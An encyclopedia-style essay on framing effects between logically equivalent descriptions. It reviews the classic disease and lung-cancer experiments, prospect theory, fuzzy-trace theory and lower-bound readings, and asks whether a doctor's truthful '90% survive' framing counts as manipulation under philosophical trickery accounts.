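# Framing effects between equivalent descriptions, and whether a truthful frame can be a trick

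## Equivalent descriptions and the charge of trickery

A framing effect is a systematic difference in judgment or choice caused by which of two equivalent descriptions people are given. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term in 1981, and much of the research since then has asked whether such effects show human choice to be irrational. Another question is whether a person who chooses a true description for its effect can be tricking the listener. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient should have an operation. She knows that patients accept it more often when they hear "90% survive" than when they hear "10% die", so she says "90% survive", and the patient agrees. She has told him nothing false, but some philosophers would say that she has manipulated him, and one family of theories treats manipulation as a kind of trick.

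She has not kept anything from him either. If 90 patients in 100 survive, he can work out that 10 die. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) that a physician could influence a patient's decision through wording alone, "without distorting or suppressing information". They pointed out that this can happen by accident, with nobody aware of it, and that people also exploit it deliberately. As an example of deliberate use, they cited the economist Richard Thaler's account of credit card lobbyists, who insisted that any difference between cash and credit prices be called a cash discount rather than a credit card surcharge. The customer pays the same under either label, but people forgo a discount more readily than they accept a surcharge.

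The complaint that the doctor's sentence is a trick starts from her reason for choosing it. The reasons she sees for operating, such as the prognosis or the lack of a good alternative, are the same under both wordings. To get the patient's agreement, she relies instead on his response to the word "survive". He probably doesn't know he has this response, and he might disown it if he learned that he would have refused after hearing "10% die". A liar also picks a sentence for its effect and not because it gives the hearer a good reason. The comparison with lying is limited, though, because a colleague who says "90% survive" from habit leaves the patient in the same state, and hardly anyone would accuse the colleague of doing anything wrong.

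The doctor's good intentions don't settle whether her wording is a trick either. Her choice of wording is a *nudge*, which steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea as a way of getting people to make better choices. Another common example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers don't agree on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Nudges that only supply information, or make it easier to understand, attract less suspicion than others. The doctor's case is awkward because it looks like one of these, since a survival rate is ordinary medical information and she has to tell the patient the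 risk somehow.

### When two descriptions are equivalent

The word "frame" has carried two meanings from the start. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 definition, quoted in Grüne-Yanoff's *Framing* (2016), made a frame the decision maker's own conception of the choice, which depends partly on the formulation of the problem and partly on the person's norms and habits. They also used the word for the formulation itself. Jullien's *All Frames Created Equal Are Not Identical* recounts that Kahneman later called this perhaps unfortunate, because it blurred the difference between what decision makers do and what others do to them. The term is clearer if it covers only the wording, so that a frame is one of several true descriptions of the same fact. A frame may then change the patient's picture of his prospects, and a charge of trickery concerns that picture.

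Two statements are logically equivalent when each must be true if the other is. "90% survive" and "10% die" are equivalent if every patient either survives or dies and the speaker means the numbers exactly. Sher and McKenzie note in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that one can usually tell whether two statements are equivalent just by inspecting them. Logical equivalence is a relation between the sentences, so it doesn't settle what a listener might infer from the speaker's use of one of them.

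In *attribute framing*, a speaker describes one thing by the good or the bad side of a single proportion. People rate beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Officials often make this kind of choice. *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, by Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, opens with a White House briefing in January 2022 at which President Biden's chief of staff announced that 70% of eligible older Americans had had a booster shot against COVID-19. It would have been just as true to announce that 30% had not. The doctor's sentence is also attribute framing, since it describes one operation by one rate, but classifications vary. Grüne-Yanoff classifies the survival and death rates of surgery as risky-choice framing because surgery is a gamble.

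*Risky-choice framing*, in the usual sense, involves a sure option and a gamble, both described as gains or both as losses. In the standard example, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Some respondents choose between a programme that will save 200 of them and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people will die under the sure programme, while the gamble offers a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. If the numbers are exact, both groups are choosing between the same two programmes, each of which saves 200 people on average. Most people take the sure option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

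Researchers also speak of framing when the two problems are less obviously the same. Jullien borrows the psychologist Deborah Frisch's distinction between *strict* framing, which redescribes a single situation, and *loose* framing, where the situations differ but economic theory treats them as equivalent. In an example of loose framing, one person receives €1,000 and then chooses between a further €500 for certain and an even chance of a further €1,000. Another receives €2,000 and then chooses between a certain loss of €500 and an even chance of losing €1,000. For both, the safe choice leaves €1,500 and the gamble leaves €1,000 or €2,000, so an economist who counts only final wealth sees one problem. Someone who thinks losing money is worse than failing to win it could disagree. The strict cases are the ones that matter for the charge of trickery, because in them nobody can reply that the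 two listeners faced different situations.

*Description invariance* is the principle that equivalent descriptions of the options should lead to the same choice. A respondent who prefers the programme that saves 200 people for certain should therefore also prefer it when it is described as "400 people will die". In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman list invariance among four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Some of these assumptions have had many critics, but they say every theorist has accepted invariance. They treat two descriptions as presenting the same problem if the decision maker would think so on reflection. This standard is the chooser's own, which gives the complaint against the doctor some of its force. If the patient would agree, on seeing the doctor's two possible sentences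 side by side, that they report the same risk, then the doctor has won his consent through a choice of wording that he himself thinks makes no difference. But invariance is a requirement on choosers, so even a clear breach of it by the patient would not show that the doctor had wronged him.

### Different words and different facts

In politics and the news, "framing" usually means emphasis framing, which picks out different aspects of an issue. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, separates it from the equivalent descriptions discussed so far. A politician speaking about families who lose their homes might stress that homelessness deprives children of safe housing, or might stress what it costs the emergency services. Neither fact follows from the other. Emphasis framing is studied far more than equivalence framing. In a systematic review of experiments on political framing,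 Brugman and a colleague found that only about one frame in ten was an equivalence frame.

A listener who hears an emphasis frame, such as one that mentions only the cost of shelters, can object that the speaker left out a fact that might have changed his mind. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) describes a harsher case, in which charities collect for a good cause without mentioning that a very high percentage of the money goes to overhead, including large salaries for the fund-raisers. Donors cannot work out the overhead from the appeal, whereas the doctor's patient can derive the death rate from the survival rate. If something is wrong with the doctor's sentence, the problem is how it presents a fact the patient already has.

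The two kinds of framing are not always easy to tell apart. Sahn and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people read that keeping a pollution rule would produce job gains, and others read that dismantling it would produce job losses. These are different claims about different policies, although they sound equivalent. By contrast, $250 a month and $3,000 a year are the same price for an education programme, yet respondents in another study liked the programme better when the price was given monthly.

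### Manipulation as trickery

To deceive someone is to induce a false belief, so a doctor who says something true deceives the patient only if the patient draws a false conclusion from it. A number of philosophers have defended a wider view of trickery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels the Trickery Account. They hold that to manipulate someone is to get them into a faulty mental state. This can be a false belief, but it can also be an emotion, desire or pattern of attention that falls short of the standards that apply to it.

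Noggle gave an early version in his 1996 paper. He pictures the manipulator as adjusting a person's three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting, and acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever away from it. A belief should be true, and it should occupy a person's attention only when it is relevant to the situation. A desire should conform to the person's own view of what there is most reason to do, which is why Noggle counts temptation as manipulation. An emotion should be appropriate to the circumstances, and it should make facts stand out in proportion to their relevance.

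One of Noggle's examples resembles the doctor's case. Jill is anxious because her employer may be about to lay off staff. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays, Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. He tells her nothing false or new, but Noggle calls this manipulation because Jack makes a fact stand out in a decision it has no bearing on. The doctor's case differs in that a survival rate is clearly relevant to whether to have surgery. If her wording misdirects the patient's attention, it must do so by giving a relevant fact more or less weight than it deserves. Noggle's account covers this too, since he also counts as a manipulator a man who sulks about where to have dinner so that his companion will treat his preference as more important than it is.

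Influence that works on feelings is not manipulative just for that reason. A speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that the listener will give their suffering its proper weight, offers what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". The difference lies in whether the speaker means to move the listener away from the ideal or towards it. A doctor who believes that the words "10% die" would terrify her patient out of all proportion could claim, with some plausibility, that she is moving him towards it. (Noggle judges by what the speaker takes the ideal to be; other defenders of the account prefer an objective standard.)

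Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition keeps Noggle's list of mental states but changes the rest. A manipulator directly influences what a person believes, wants or feels, and the person then "falls short of ideals" for those states, in ways that are typically not in the person's self-interest or probably not in the present context. Her wording describes an influence that has taken effect, whereas Noggle defines an attempt, which may fail. Her clause about self-interest probably does not excuse the doctor, even if the operation really is good for the patient, because it also covers ways of falling short that are *typically* bad for people, and misjudging a surgical risk is plausibly one of them.

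Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, restates the idea as the Mistake Account, which holds that an influence is manipulative when it works by causing a mistake in its target's mental states or mental processes. He was looking for a feature common to every form of manipulation, including nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not cause a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. He argues that these tactics work when the target chooses akratically, that is, against their own better judgment. Including mental processes also matters for framing, because a patient might have only true beliefs and appropriate emotions and still make a mistake in moving from them to a decision.

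In rival theories, whether the doctor manipulates the patient depends on other features of the case. One theory looks at whether the influence is hidden, so that the patient could not easily become aware of how the wording affects him. Another looks at whether it is a form of pressure, so that refusing the doctor would have unpleasant consequences for him. Against the hidden-influence view, Noggle (2021) objects in *Manipulation in Politics* that nagging and guilt trips manipulate people openly. The pressure view hardly applies to a doctor who only reports a survival rate.

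Under the trickery account, whether the doctor has tricked her patient depends on how the frame works and whether the mental state it produces is faulty. Knowing that her words are true and that she chose them for their effect does not settle the question. Hearing "90% survive" may make the patient less afraid than a one-in-ten chance of death warrants, in which case his emotion is faulty. He may instead take the figure as a minimum and expect better odds than he has. Or he may infer from her wording that she thinks well of the operation, and since she does, he would have learned something true.

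## The experiments, and the explanation by gains, losses and attention

Psychologists have offered several explanations of why a word like "survive" influences people's decisions, most of them built to fit a few experiments from the 1980s. The oldest explanations appeal to gains and losses, to feeling or to attention. If these are right, the word can change a patient's decision without giving him a false belief.

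### The founding experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave the disease problem to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia in short classroom questionnaires. Of the 152 students who read about lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain. A separate group of 155 read about deaths, and only 22% of them chose the same programme, described as "400 people will die". The students had to pick one of the programmes, so nobody could reply that the two were equally good. Tversky and Kahneman had seen the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

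A cautious person may reasonably prefer the sure programme, and a bolder person the gamble. The puzzle is why the share choosing the sure programme fell by 50 percentage points between two groups who differed only in the wording they read.

The lung cancer experiment is closer to the doctor's situation. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients in 100 would be alive at three points in time, and others read how many would be dead.

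| Per 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Radiation: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

Surgery gives patients a better chance than radiation of living for five years, but ten in 100 die during or soon after the operation, while none die during radiation. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of people who read the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students with statistical training than among clinic patients.

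Most people chose surgery under either wording (82% and 56%). If the doctor's patients resembled these respondents, most would agree to surgery whichever wording she used, and the wording would change the choice of roughly one in four. That is only a guess, because the respondents were imagining an illness and comparing two treatments on paper. McNeil and colleagues also found that more people chose surgery when the treatments were named, and that more chose it when the figures gave life expectancy instead of probabilities.

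Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, ran the ground beef experiment, which involved no risk. Consumers rated the meat higher on several qualities when it was labeled "75% lean" rather than "25% fat", but the difference shrank once they had tasted it. Levin and Gaeth explained this with an averaging model, in which a person's judgment of a product is a weighted average of separate impressions. For example, if "lean" is worth 6 points, "fat" 4 and the taste 5, the labels alone leave a gap of two points. If the taste then carries as much weight as the label, the averages become 5.5 and 4.5, which halves the gap. A patient can't try an operation before agreeing to it, so he has less information to weigh against the doctor's words.

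The same research group later tested chocolate in realistic packaging, labelled either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, found an effect only among women, for whom the fat content was particularly salient. To have an effect, a label apparently has to describe something the person already cares about, such as a death rate.

### How large the effects are

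Researchers have reproduced the disease result many times, usually with a smaller effect than in 1981. They often measure the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) collects the main estimates. Kühberger's own 1998 meta-analysis, which pooled more than 200 effects from about 30,000 participants, gave a *d* of 0.31. In 2018 he and Steiger repeated the analysis and corrected for publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and leave others unpublished. The estimate rose to 0.52. Such corrections normally lower an estimate, and Kühberger takes the rise to mean that framing research has no publication bias.

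Replications that pool every result avoid the problem. In the Many Labs project, 36 teams ran the disease problem and together found a *d* of 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a closely related measure for percentages, on which the 1981 result is about 1.05. The effect is therefore a little under 60% of its original size. A meta-analysis of more than 40 studies found that 63% of people took the sure option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss. Kühberger also describes a 2022 study in which the psychologist Michael DeKay and colleagues varied almost everything about the problem, including the odds, the layout, and whether human lives, animals, crops or money were at stake. The gap between the two frames averaged 26 percentage points.

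At least one attempt to reproduce the effect clearly failed. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 to choose between two ways of loosening COVID-19 restrictions in their state, with the same 600 lives and the same odds as in the original. The share who took the sure option differed by only about five points between the "saved" and "deaths" wordings, a gap that chance could easily produce. Gaines's other evidence doesn't support the idea that the effect fades when people take the decision seriously. He compares his result with 11 others from the same year, and most of them are at least as large as the Many Labs estimate. His respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a gap of about 20 points, although there were too few of them to rule out chance.

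His "saved" version differed from the original by referring to "200 of those 600 people", which might matter because it makes the other 400 easier to notice. Gaines doubts that this explains the failure, because the answers to the "deaths" version differed most from those of 1981.

There is less evidence on attribute framing. Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis, which covered 25 studies of food. The overall *d* was 0.47, but the effect was large for attitudes (0.82) and close to zero for intentions (0.05). Shoppers may think better of "lean" beef without planning to buy more of it. If the food results carried over to medicine, the doctor's sentence would improve her patient's opinion of the operation but have little influence on his consent. The lung cancer experiment suggests a larger influence on consent, since its respondents had to choose. In the neighbouring field of moral judgment,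 McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found a *d* of 0.50.

The effect of a frame on choice tends to be larger under time pressure and smaller when experimenters make people deliberate. Kühberger and colleagues used real money in one experiment and found the usual pattern only when the sums were fairly large; with small sums, people simply gambled. Numeracy, age and thinking style make surprisingly little difference. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that the effect changes when the outcomes are improbable, and when the problem gives percentages of lives instead of numbers. DeKay and Garge (2023), in *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect*, present evidence that the effect grows and then shrinks as the probability rises. The wording of the options matters more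 than any of these factors. By choosing which outcomes to mention, experimenters can enlarge, eliminate or reverse the effect.

### Gains, losses and a curved scale

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with prospect theory, their 1979 description of how people actually choose between risky options. The theory divides a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, the person represents each outcome as a gain or a loss from a *reference point*, the level that counts as zero. In the evaluation phase, the person values those gains and losses and picks the option with the higher total.

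The wording has its effect in the editing phase. The reference point is usually what a person has now, but Kahneman and Tversky allowed that the formulation of the problem and the person's expectations could shift it. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, suggests how this could happen in the disease problem. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" presumably starts from the expectation that all 600 will die, and so counts the 200 as a gain, while someone who reads "400 people will die" perhaps starts from the hope that everybody will live, and so counts the 400 as a loss. Fisher is right to say "presumably" and "perhaps", because the theory has no rule for deriving a reference point from a sentence.

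For the evaluation phase there is a formula. If an option yields outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* with probability *q*, its value is

V = w(p) · v(x) + w(q) · v(y)

Here *v* gives the value of a gain or a loss, and *w* turns a probability into a decision weight. The weights exaggerate small probabilities and understate moderate and large ones. The value function flattens away from the reference point, so the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels bigger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same is true of losses. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called *loss aversion*.

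In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the shape of the curve. For the median participant, a gain of x had a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x had a value of −2.25 · x^0.88, where the multiplier 2.25 reflects loss aversion. Because these figures come from choices about money, applying them to lives is only an illustration, but it shows where the preference comes from. The table uses plain probabilities instead of decision weights and, for now, leaves out the multiplier.

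| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (higher is better) | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| Deaths (higher is worse) | 400^0.88 ≈ 195 | ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 186 |

The sure option is worth more than the gamble when the outcomes are gains, but the gamble is less bad than the sure option when they are losses. The other branch of each gamble adds nothing to its value, because an outcome in which nobody is saved, or nobody dies, is at the reference point and so has a value of zero.

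Loss aversion doesn't explain the disease problem, at least in this calculation, though people often say it does. Both options in the second row are losses, so the multiplier applies to both, and 195 against 186 becomes about 439 against 418. The gamble is still less bad, as it would be with a multiplier of 1 or 10. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates in which the average multiplier was 1.955, and using that figure wouldn't change the choice either.

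With an exponent of 1, the curve would be a straight line, the sure option and the gamble would tie in both rows, and the wording would make no difference. With an exponent of 0.88, saving the first 200 people is worth more than a third of saving all 600. The sure gain is worth 3^0.12, or about 1.14, times as much as the gamble, however many lives are at stake. The sure loss is 1.5^0.12, or about 1.05, times as bad as the gamble. That 5% difference looks too small to explain why 78% of the students gambled when they read about deaths, but the decision weights help explain it. If a two-thirds chance carried a weight of 0.6, say, the gamble's badness would fall from 186 to about 167.

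The same curve fits the lung cancer choices if outcomes are counted in patients per 100. Just after treatment, radiation has 100 survivors and surgery has 90, a difference worth about 5.1 on the scale of gains. Counted as losses, the difference between no deaths and ten is worth about 7.6, before any multiplier, because it lies next to the reference point, where the curve is steepest. Surgery's advantage at five years is larger when counted in survivors. The difference between 34 and 22 survivors is worth about 7.1, while the difference between 66 and 78 deaths is worth about 6.3. Radiation should therefore look better in the mortality frame than in the survival frame, and it did. The doctor's two sentences differ in the same way, because "10% die" puts the ten deaths right beside zero, while "90% survive" makes them a small shortfall where the curve is flatter.

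There is good evidence that people treat gains and losses differently. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices about money. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $250 on average. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik found an effect much like this in starlings. They accustomed some birds to getting one food pellet for a peck and others to getting seven. The birds then chose between four pellets every time and an even chance of two or six. Both options gave the first group more than they were used to and the second group less. These results support the idea of a reference point, but they don't show that the word "saved" can set one.

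The theory has other difficulties. A later version implies that the disease effect should reverse when the probabilities are low, but a 1999 meta-analysis found no reversal. About a quarter of respondents don't choose as the theory predicts, and it has no account of error that would explain their choices. Kühberger argues that the theory also doesn't cover the ground beef experiment, because people rating beef aren't choosing between a safe option and a risky one. The doctor's sentence would be a borderline case, and researchers classify it in different ways.

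### Feeling and attention

Prospect theory describes a curve without explaining why people have it. Kühberger complains that the usual justification for its shape is that it fits the data. Explanations based on emotion are meant to supply a reason. In one version, a sure gain feels good and a sure loss feels bad, while a gamble contains some of each and leaves people feeling about the same as before. People therefore prefer the sure gain to the gamble, and the gamble to the sure loss.

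If so, a change of wording should change how people see the sure option but not how they see the gamble. Kühberger and Gradl tested this in 2013 by asking people to evaluate each option separately instead of choosing between them. The frame changed their evaluations of the sure option and had little effect on those of the gamble. This suggests that the disease problem may be a special case of attribute framing. People would be reacting to "200 people will be saved" much as they react to "75% lean" or the doctor's "90% survive".

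Kühberger and Wiener proposed another version, based on motives. In their model, a person who mainly wants to prevent bad outcomes treats a loss as bad and sees little difference between breaking even and gaining. Such a person will gamble to escape a certain loss. The model explains choices between gains less well, because this person has no particular reason to play safe there. It can still predict a framing effect if the urge to avoid the sure loss is strong enough.

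Kühberger concludes that the brain evidence can't decide between the explanations of framing effects. In 2006 De Martino and colleagues reported more activity in the amygdala, a region often associated with fear, when people chose in line with the frame. When people chose against it, an area associated with effortful control was more active. At the time, this seemed to show that framing effects come from a quick emotional response that some people manage to correct. But a 2017 study found no direct role for the amygdala. Another study that year, which combined new scans with a meta-analysis, linked choices in line with the frame to the pattern of a brain at rest, which looks more like a lack of effort than strong emotion.

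Gaines's survey weakly supports emotion as an explanation. Respondents who were losing sleep over the pandemic showed a gap of about 14 points between the wordings, while the rest showed a gap of three points in the opposite direction. But the groups were small, and the respondents who were losing sleep may also have thought harder about the question.

According to the explanation by attention, people think about what is in front of them. "200 people will be saved" mentions the survivors and leaves the reader to work out that 400 will die. The subtraction is easy, but many people don't do it, or do it and keep thinking about the 200. When experimenters add the 400 deaths to the description of the sure option, the effect often disappears. For attribute framing, many researchers favour a similar explanation by association, in which "lean" brings good things to mind and "fat" brings bad ones.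 Kühberger takes recent work on tasting as a sign that thoughts matter more than feelings here, because a label has less effect, or none, once people have experience of the product.

Feeling and attention are hard to separate in practice. A patient who is thinking about the 10 who die will probably be more frightened than one who is thinking about the 90 who live, and the fear will keep his mind on the 10. An experiment that changes the wording therefore changes both. The difference still matters for the charge against the doctor, because the trickery account has separate standards for emotion and attention. A patient might give the deaths too little thought and still feel about as worried as he should.

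### Deciding on the gist

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people take in a number both exactly and as a rough gist, and they prefer to decide using the roughest version that will do. "200 people will be saved" becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". Saving some people is better than saving no one, and only the gamble risks saving no one, so people choose the sure option. When the options are described in terms of deaths, the sure option becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no one will die". Only the gamble now offers a chance that no one will die, so people choose it.

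Fuzzy-trace theory explains the framing effect without a curve or arithmetic. Its predictions differ from prospect theory's when experimenters delete the clause about a two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved. In prospect theory, saving nobody has a value of zero, so the clause adds nothing to the value of the gamble and people should choose as before. In fuzzy-trace theory, people avoid the gamble only because of the clause, and without it they are choosing between "some saved" and "some saved". Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears when experimenters delete the clause.

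That counts against prospect theory, but it doesn't settle the matter in favor of fuzzy-trace theory. Emotion could explain the result just as well, since the deletion turns a mixed gamble into a purely pleasant one, and so could attention, since the bad outcome is no longer there to look at. Researchers have therefore compared many wordings at once. For *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), DeKay and Dou wrote nine gain versions and nine loss versions of the disease-type choice, which can be paired in 81 ways, and tested them on 906 people online and 521 students. Much of the variation in people's willingness to gamble was explained by the gist of the wording, meaning whether it mentioned good or bad outcomes. Prospect theory predicts no such variation. But a considerable framing effect remained after DeKay and Dou balanced the versions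 against each other.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who closely matched the American population and got all the same results. Evidently, only part of the effect comes from which outcomes the options mention. Kühberger describes a study by Huizenga and colleagues that tested precise predictions from four rival models against each other. A hybrid fitted most people's choices best, so the theories may each be right about part of what goes on, possibly in the same person.

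### What would be wrong with the patient's state of mind

Suppose one of these explanations is true of the doctor's patient. If she asked him, just before he signed the consent form, how many patients in 100 die, he would answer ten. He has no false belief about the risk, and she hasn't deceived him about it. If she has tricked him, something else in his state of mind must be at fault, and what that is depends on the explanation.

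If prospect theory is right, she has shifted his reference point, so that he treats the 90 survivors as a gain when he might have treated the ten deaths as a loss. A reference point isn't a belief, so it can't be true or false. To call his faulty, one would have to say which one he should have used, and that is hard. In the disease problem, one could plausibly start from the 600 deaths that will happen if nobody acts, which would make "saved" the right description, but Kühberger says there is nothing to gain because lives can only be lost. A patient who feels well today, and who may live for years or months without the operation, has several possible reference points.

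If the frame works through emotion, the fault would be a feeling out of proportion to the risk. A one-in-ten chance of death deserves a certain amount of fear, and "90% survive" may leave a patient with less than that. Or the fear may be about right after "90% survive" and excessive after "10% die". The experiments can't tell these cases apart, because they measure the difference between two groups, not whether either group felt the right amount of fear.

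If attention explains the effect, the patient would know about the ten deaths but think mostly about the survivors, so he would give the deaths less weight than he should when considering the operation. The doctor's wording would draw his attention away from a relevant fact without hiding it, unlike Jack's reminder about the layoffs in Noggle's example, which drew attention to an irrelevant one.

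Fuzzy-trace theory fits this list less neatly. A patient who decides on the thought that "some people die" has a true belief and is thinking about the right thing. But he leaves the number out of his decision, even though he knows it and it matters a great deal whether "some" means one patient in 100 or 50 in 100. He goes wrong in getting from his beliefs to his choice, which is the kind of mistake Noggle included when he extended his account to mental processes.

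## When listeners hear a number as a minimum

A patient who hears "90% survive" may not know that 10% die, though the explanations by gains and losses, feeling, attention and gist all assume he does. People often use a number to state a minimum. A host who asks whether a neighbour has four chairs wants to know whether there are at least four. If the patient hears "at least 90% survive", he thinks the death rate is 10% at most. Another patient, who hears "at least 10% die", thinks it could be higher. The two would then disagree about how risky the operation is, and it would be no surprise if they made different decisions.

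Hearing a number as a minimum is called the lower-bound reading. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, traces its use as an explanation of framing effects to 1986 or earlier, but the psychologist David Mandel ran the first direct test only in 2014.

### Why the two wordings would differ

The usual proof that the two sure programmes in the disease problem are the same is that if 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die. It works only if "200" means exactly 200.

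| Wording | Survivors if the number is exact | Survivors if the number is a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| "200 people will be saved" | 200 | 200 to 600 |
| "400 people will die" | 200 | 0 to 200 |

The ranges in the last column have only one number in common. The gamble saves 200 people on average in both frames, because its description covers both branches and leaves the reader little to fill in. Suppose a reader expects the actual number for the sure programme to be 20 higher than the stated one. He then expects it to save 220 people if he reads about lives saved, and 180 if he reads about deaths. If he wants to save as many people as possible on average, he should choose the sure programme in the first case and the gamble in the second.

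Most people do that, and this explanation doesn't depend on a curve, fear or inattention. The reader also doesn't violate description invariance, because he doesn't understand the two descriptions as equivalent. Mandel concluded that for most people the two sure options describe different events, and that the best-known framing effect therefore isn't strictly a framing effect.

### How many people hear a minimum

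In one of his experiments, Mandel told 147 participants about 600 people stranded in a war zone and had them choose between a sure plan and a risky one. He then asked whether they had taken the number in the sure plan to mean at most, exactly or at least that many. Yeo reports in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* that when the sure plan mentioned only the survivors or only the dead, 64% answered "at least" and 30% "exactly". The framing effect appeared only among those who had answered "at least".

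The weakness of this evidence is that the question came straight after the choice. Chick, Reyna and Corbin, who favour fuzzy-trace theory, objected in 2016 that people might pick whichever reading made their choice look sensible. Later work by the linguist Berry Claus suggests they were right. *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* (Claus and Walch, 2024) describes how Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question. In that study, 79% of participants reported an exact reading, and they also showed a framing effect.

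Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, asked less directly. They told 902 people that 1,000 displaced civilians were in danger, and that an analyst thought it likely (or unlikely) that half of them would survive (or die). Participants then estimated the exact number. If "half" means exactly half, "likely that half will survive" and "likely that half will die" should both lead to an estimate of about 500 survivors. The average estimates were 554 and 465. With "unlikely", the order reversed: the averages were 424 survivors in the "survive" version and 633 in the "die" version. People who hear "half" as "at least half" would be expected to answer this way, because if it is unlikely that at least half will survive, then fewer than half probably will. Two further experiments showed the same general pattern.

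About two-thirds of the individual estimates were consistent with a minimum reading. The share of people who hear a minimum may be smaller, since someone with no view could land on the right side of 500 by luck. If a little over a third of the participants heard a minimum and everyone else guessed at random, the result would be the same. But it is hard to dismiss the reading as carelessness, because the people whose estimates fitted it were no less coherent in their other answers, and in two of the three experiments they were slightly better with numbers.

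### Making the number exact

If minimum readings cause the framing effect, adding "exactly" should remove it. Mandel tested this on 228 people, each of whom saw only one frame. With the ordinary wording, 58% chose the sure plan when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With "at least", the gap was large. He found the same pattern in another experiment where everyone saw both frames.

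The psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated Mandel's 228-person experiment with about 98 people in each group instead of about 38, and reported the results in *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013) on the blog Data Colada. They found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". They also pointed out that the drop in the framing gap in Mandel's experiment, from 32 points to 16, was not statistically significant. Uri Simonsohn, who writes the blog with them, includes "exactly" in the version he gives his students every year, and the effect has always appeared. According to Fisher, Mandel replied that his results and theirs did not differ significantly either. He also noticed that their participants hardly distinguished "exactly" from "at least", which is strange and might mean that they weren't reading closely.

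Claus and Walch ran the experiment in German with 52 students, who answered both versions with other tasks in between. They also found an effect.

| Wording with "exactly" | Sure option, lives saved | Sure option, deaths | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, one frame each | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes (250 students) | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Claus and Walch | 52% | 35% | 17 |

The gaps that Mandel and Claus and Walch found are almost the same size, though Claus and Walch treat only their own as evidence of an effect. Mandel's experiment was too small to show that the effect had disappeared. With 38 people in a group, a gap of 16 points is compatible with no effect and also with one as large as Simonsohn's.

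Chick and colleagues used worked examples to teach participants that the unstated part of an option was the total minus the stated part. They tested participants on this before and after the choice, and excluded those who didn't apply it. A framing effect remained among the rest, so for these participants, at least, it can't have come from hearing the number as a minimum.

Claus and Walch's most telling experiments used the German equivalents of "up to" and "at most". Both phrases make the number a maximum, so both should reverse the framing effect if people choose by the range of possible outcomes, but only "at most" did. With "up to", 59% chose the sure plan when it was described in terms of lives saved and 45% when it was described in terms of deaths, which is the usual direction. With "at most", the figures were 42% and 56%. Yet participants gave much the same ranges for the two phrases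 when asked to estimate the numbers. Claus and Walch suggest that "at most 200 will be saved" draws people's attention to those who won't be saved, while "up to 200" keeps it on those who will.

### Filling in the missing half

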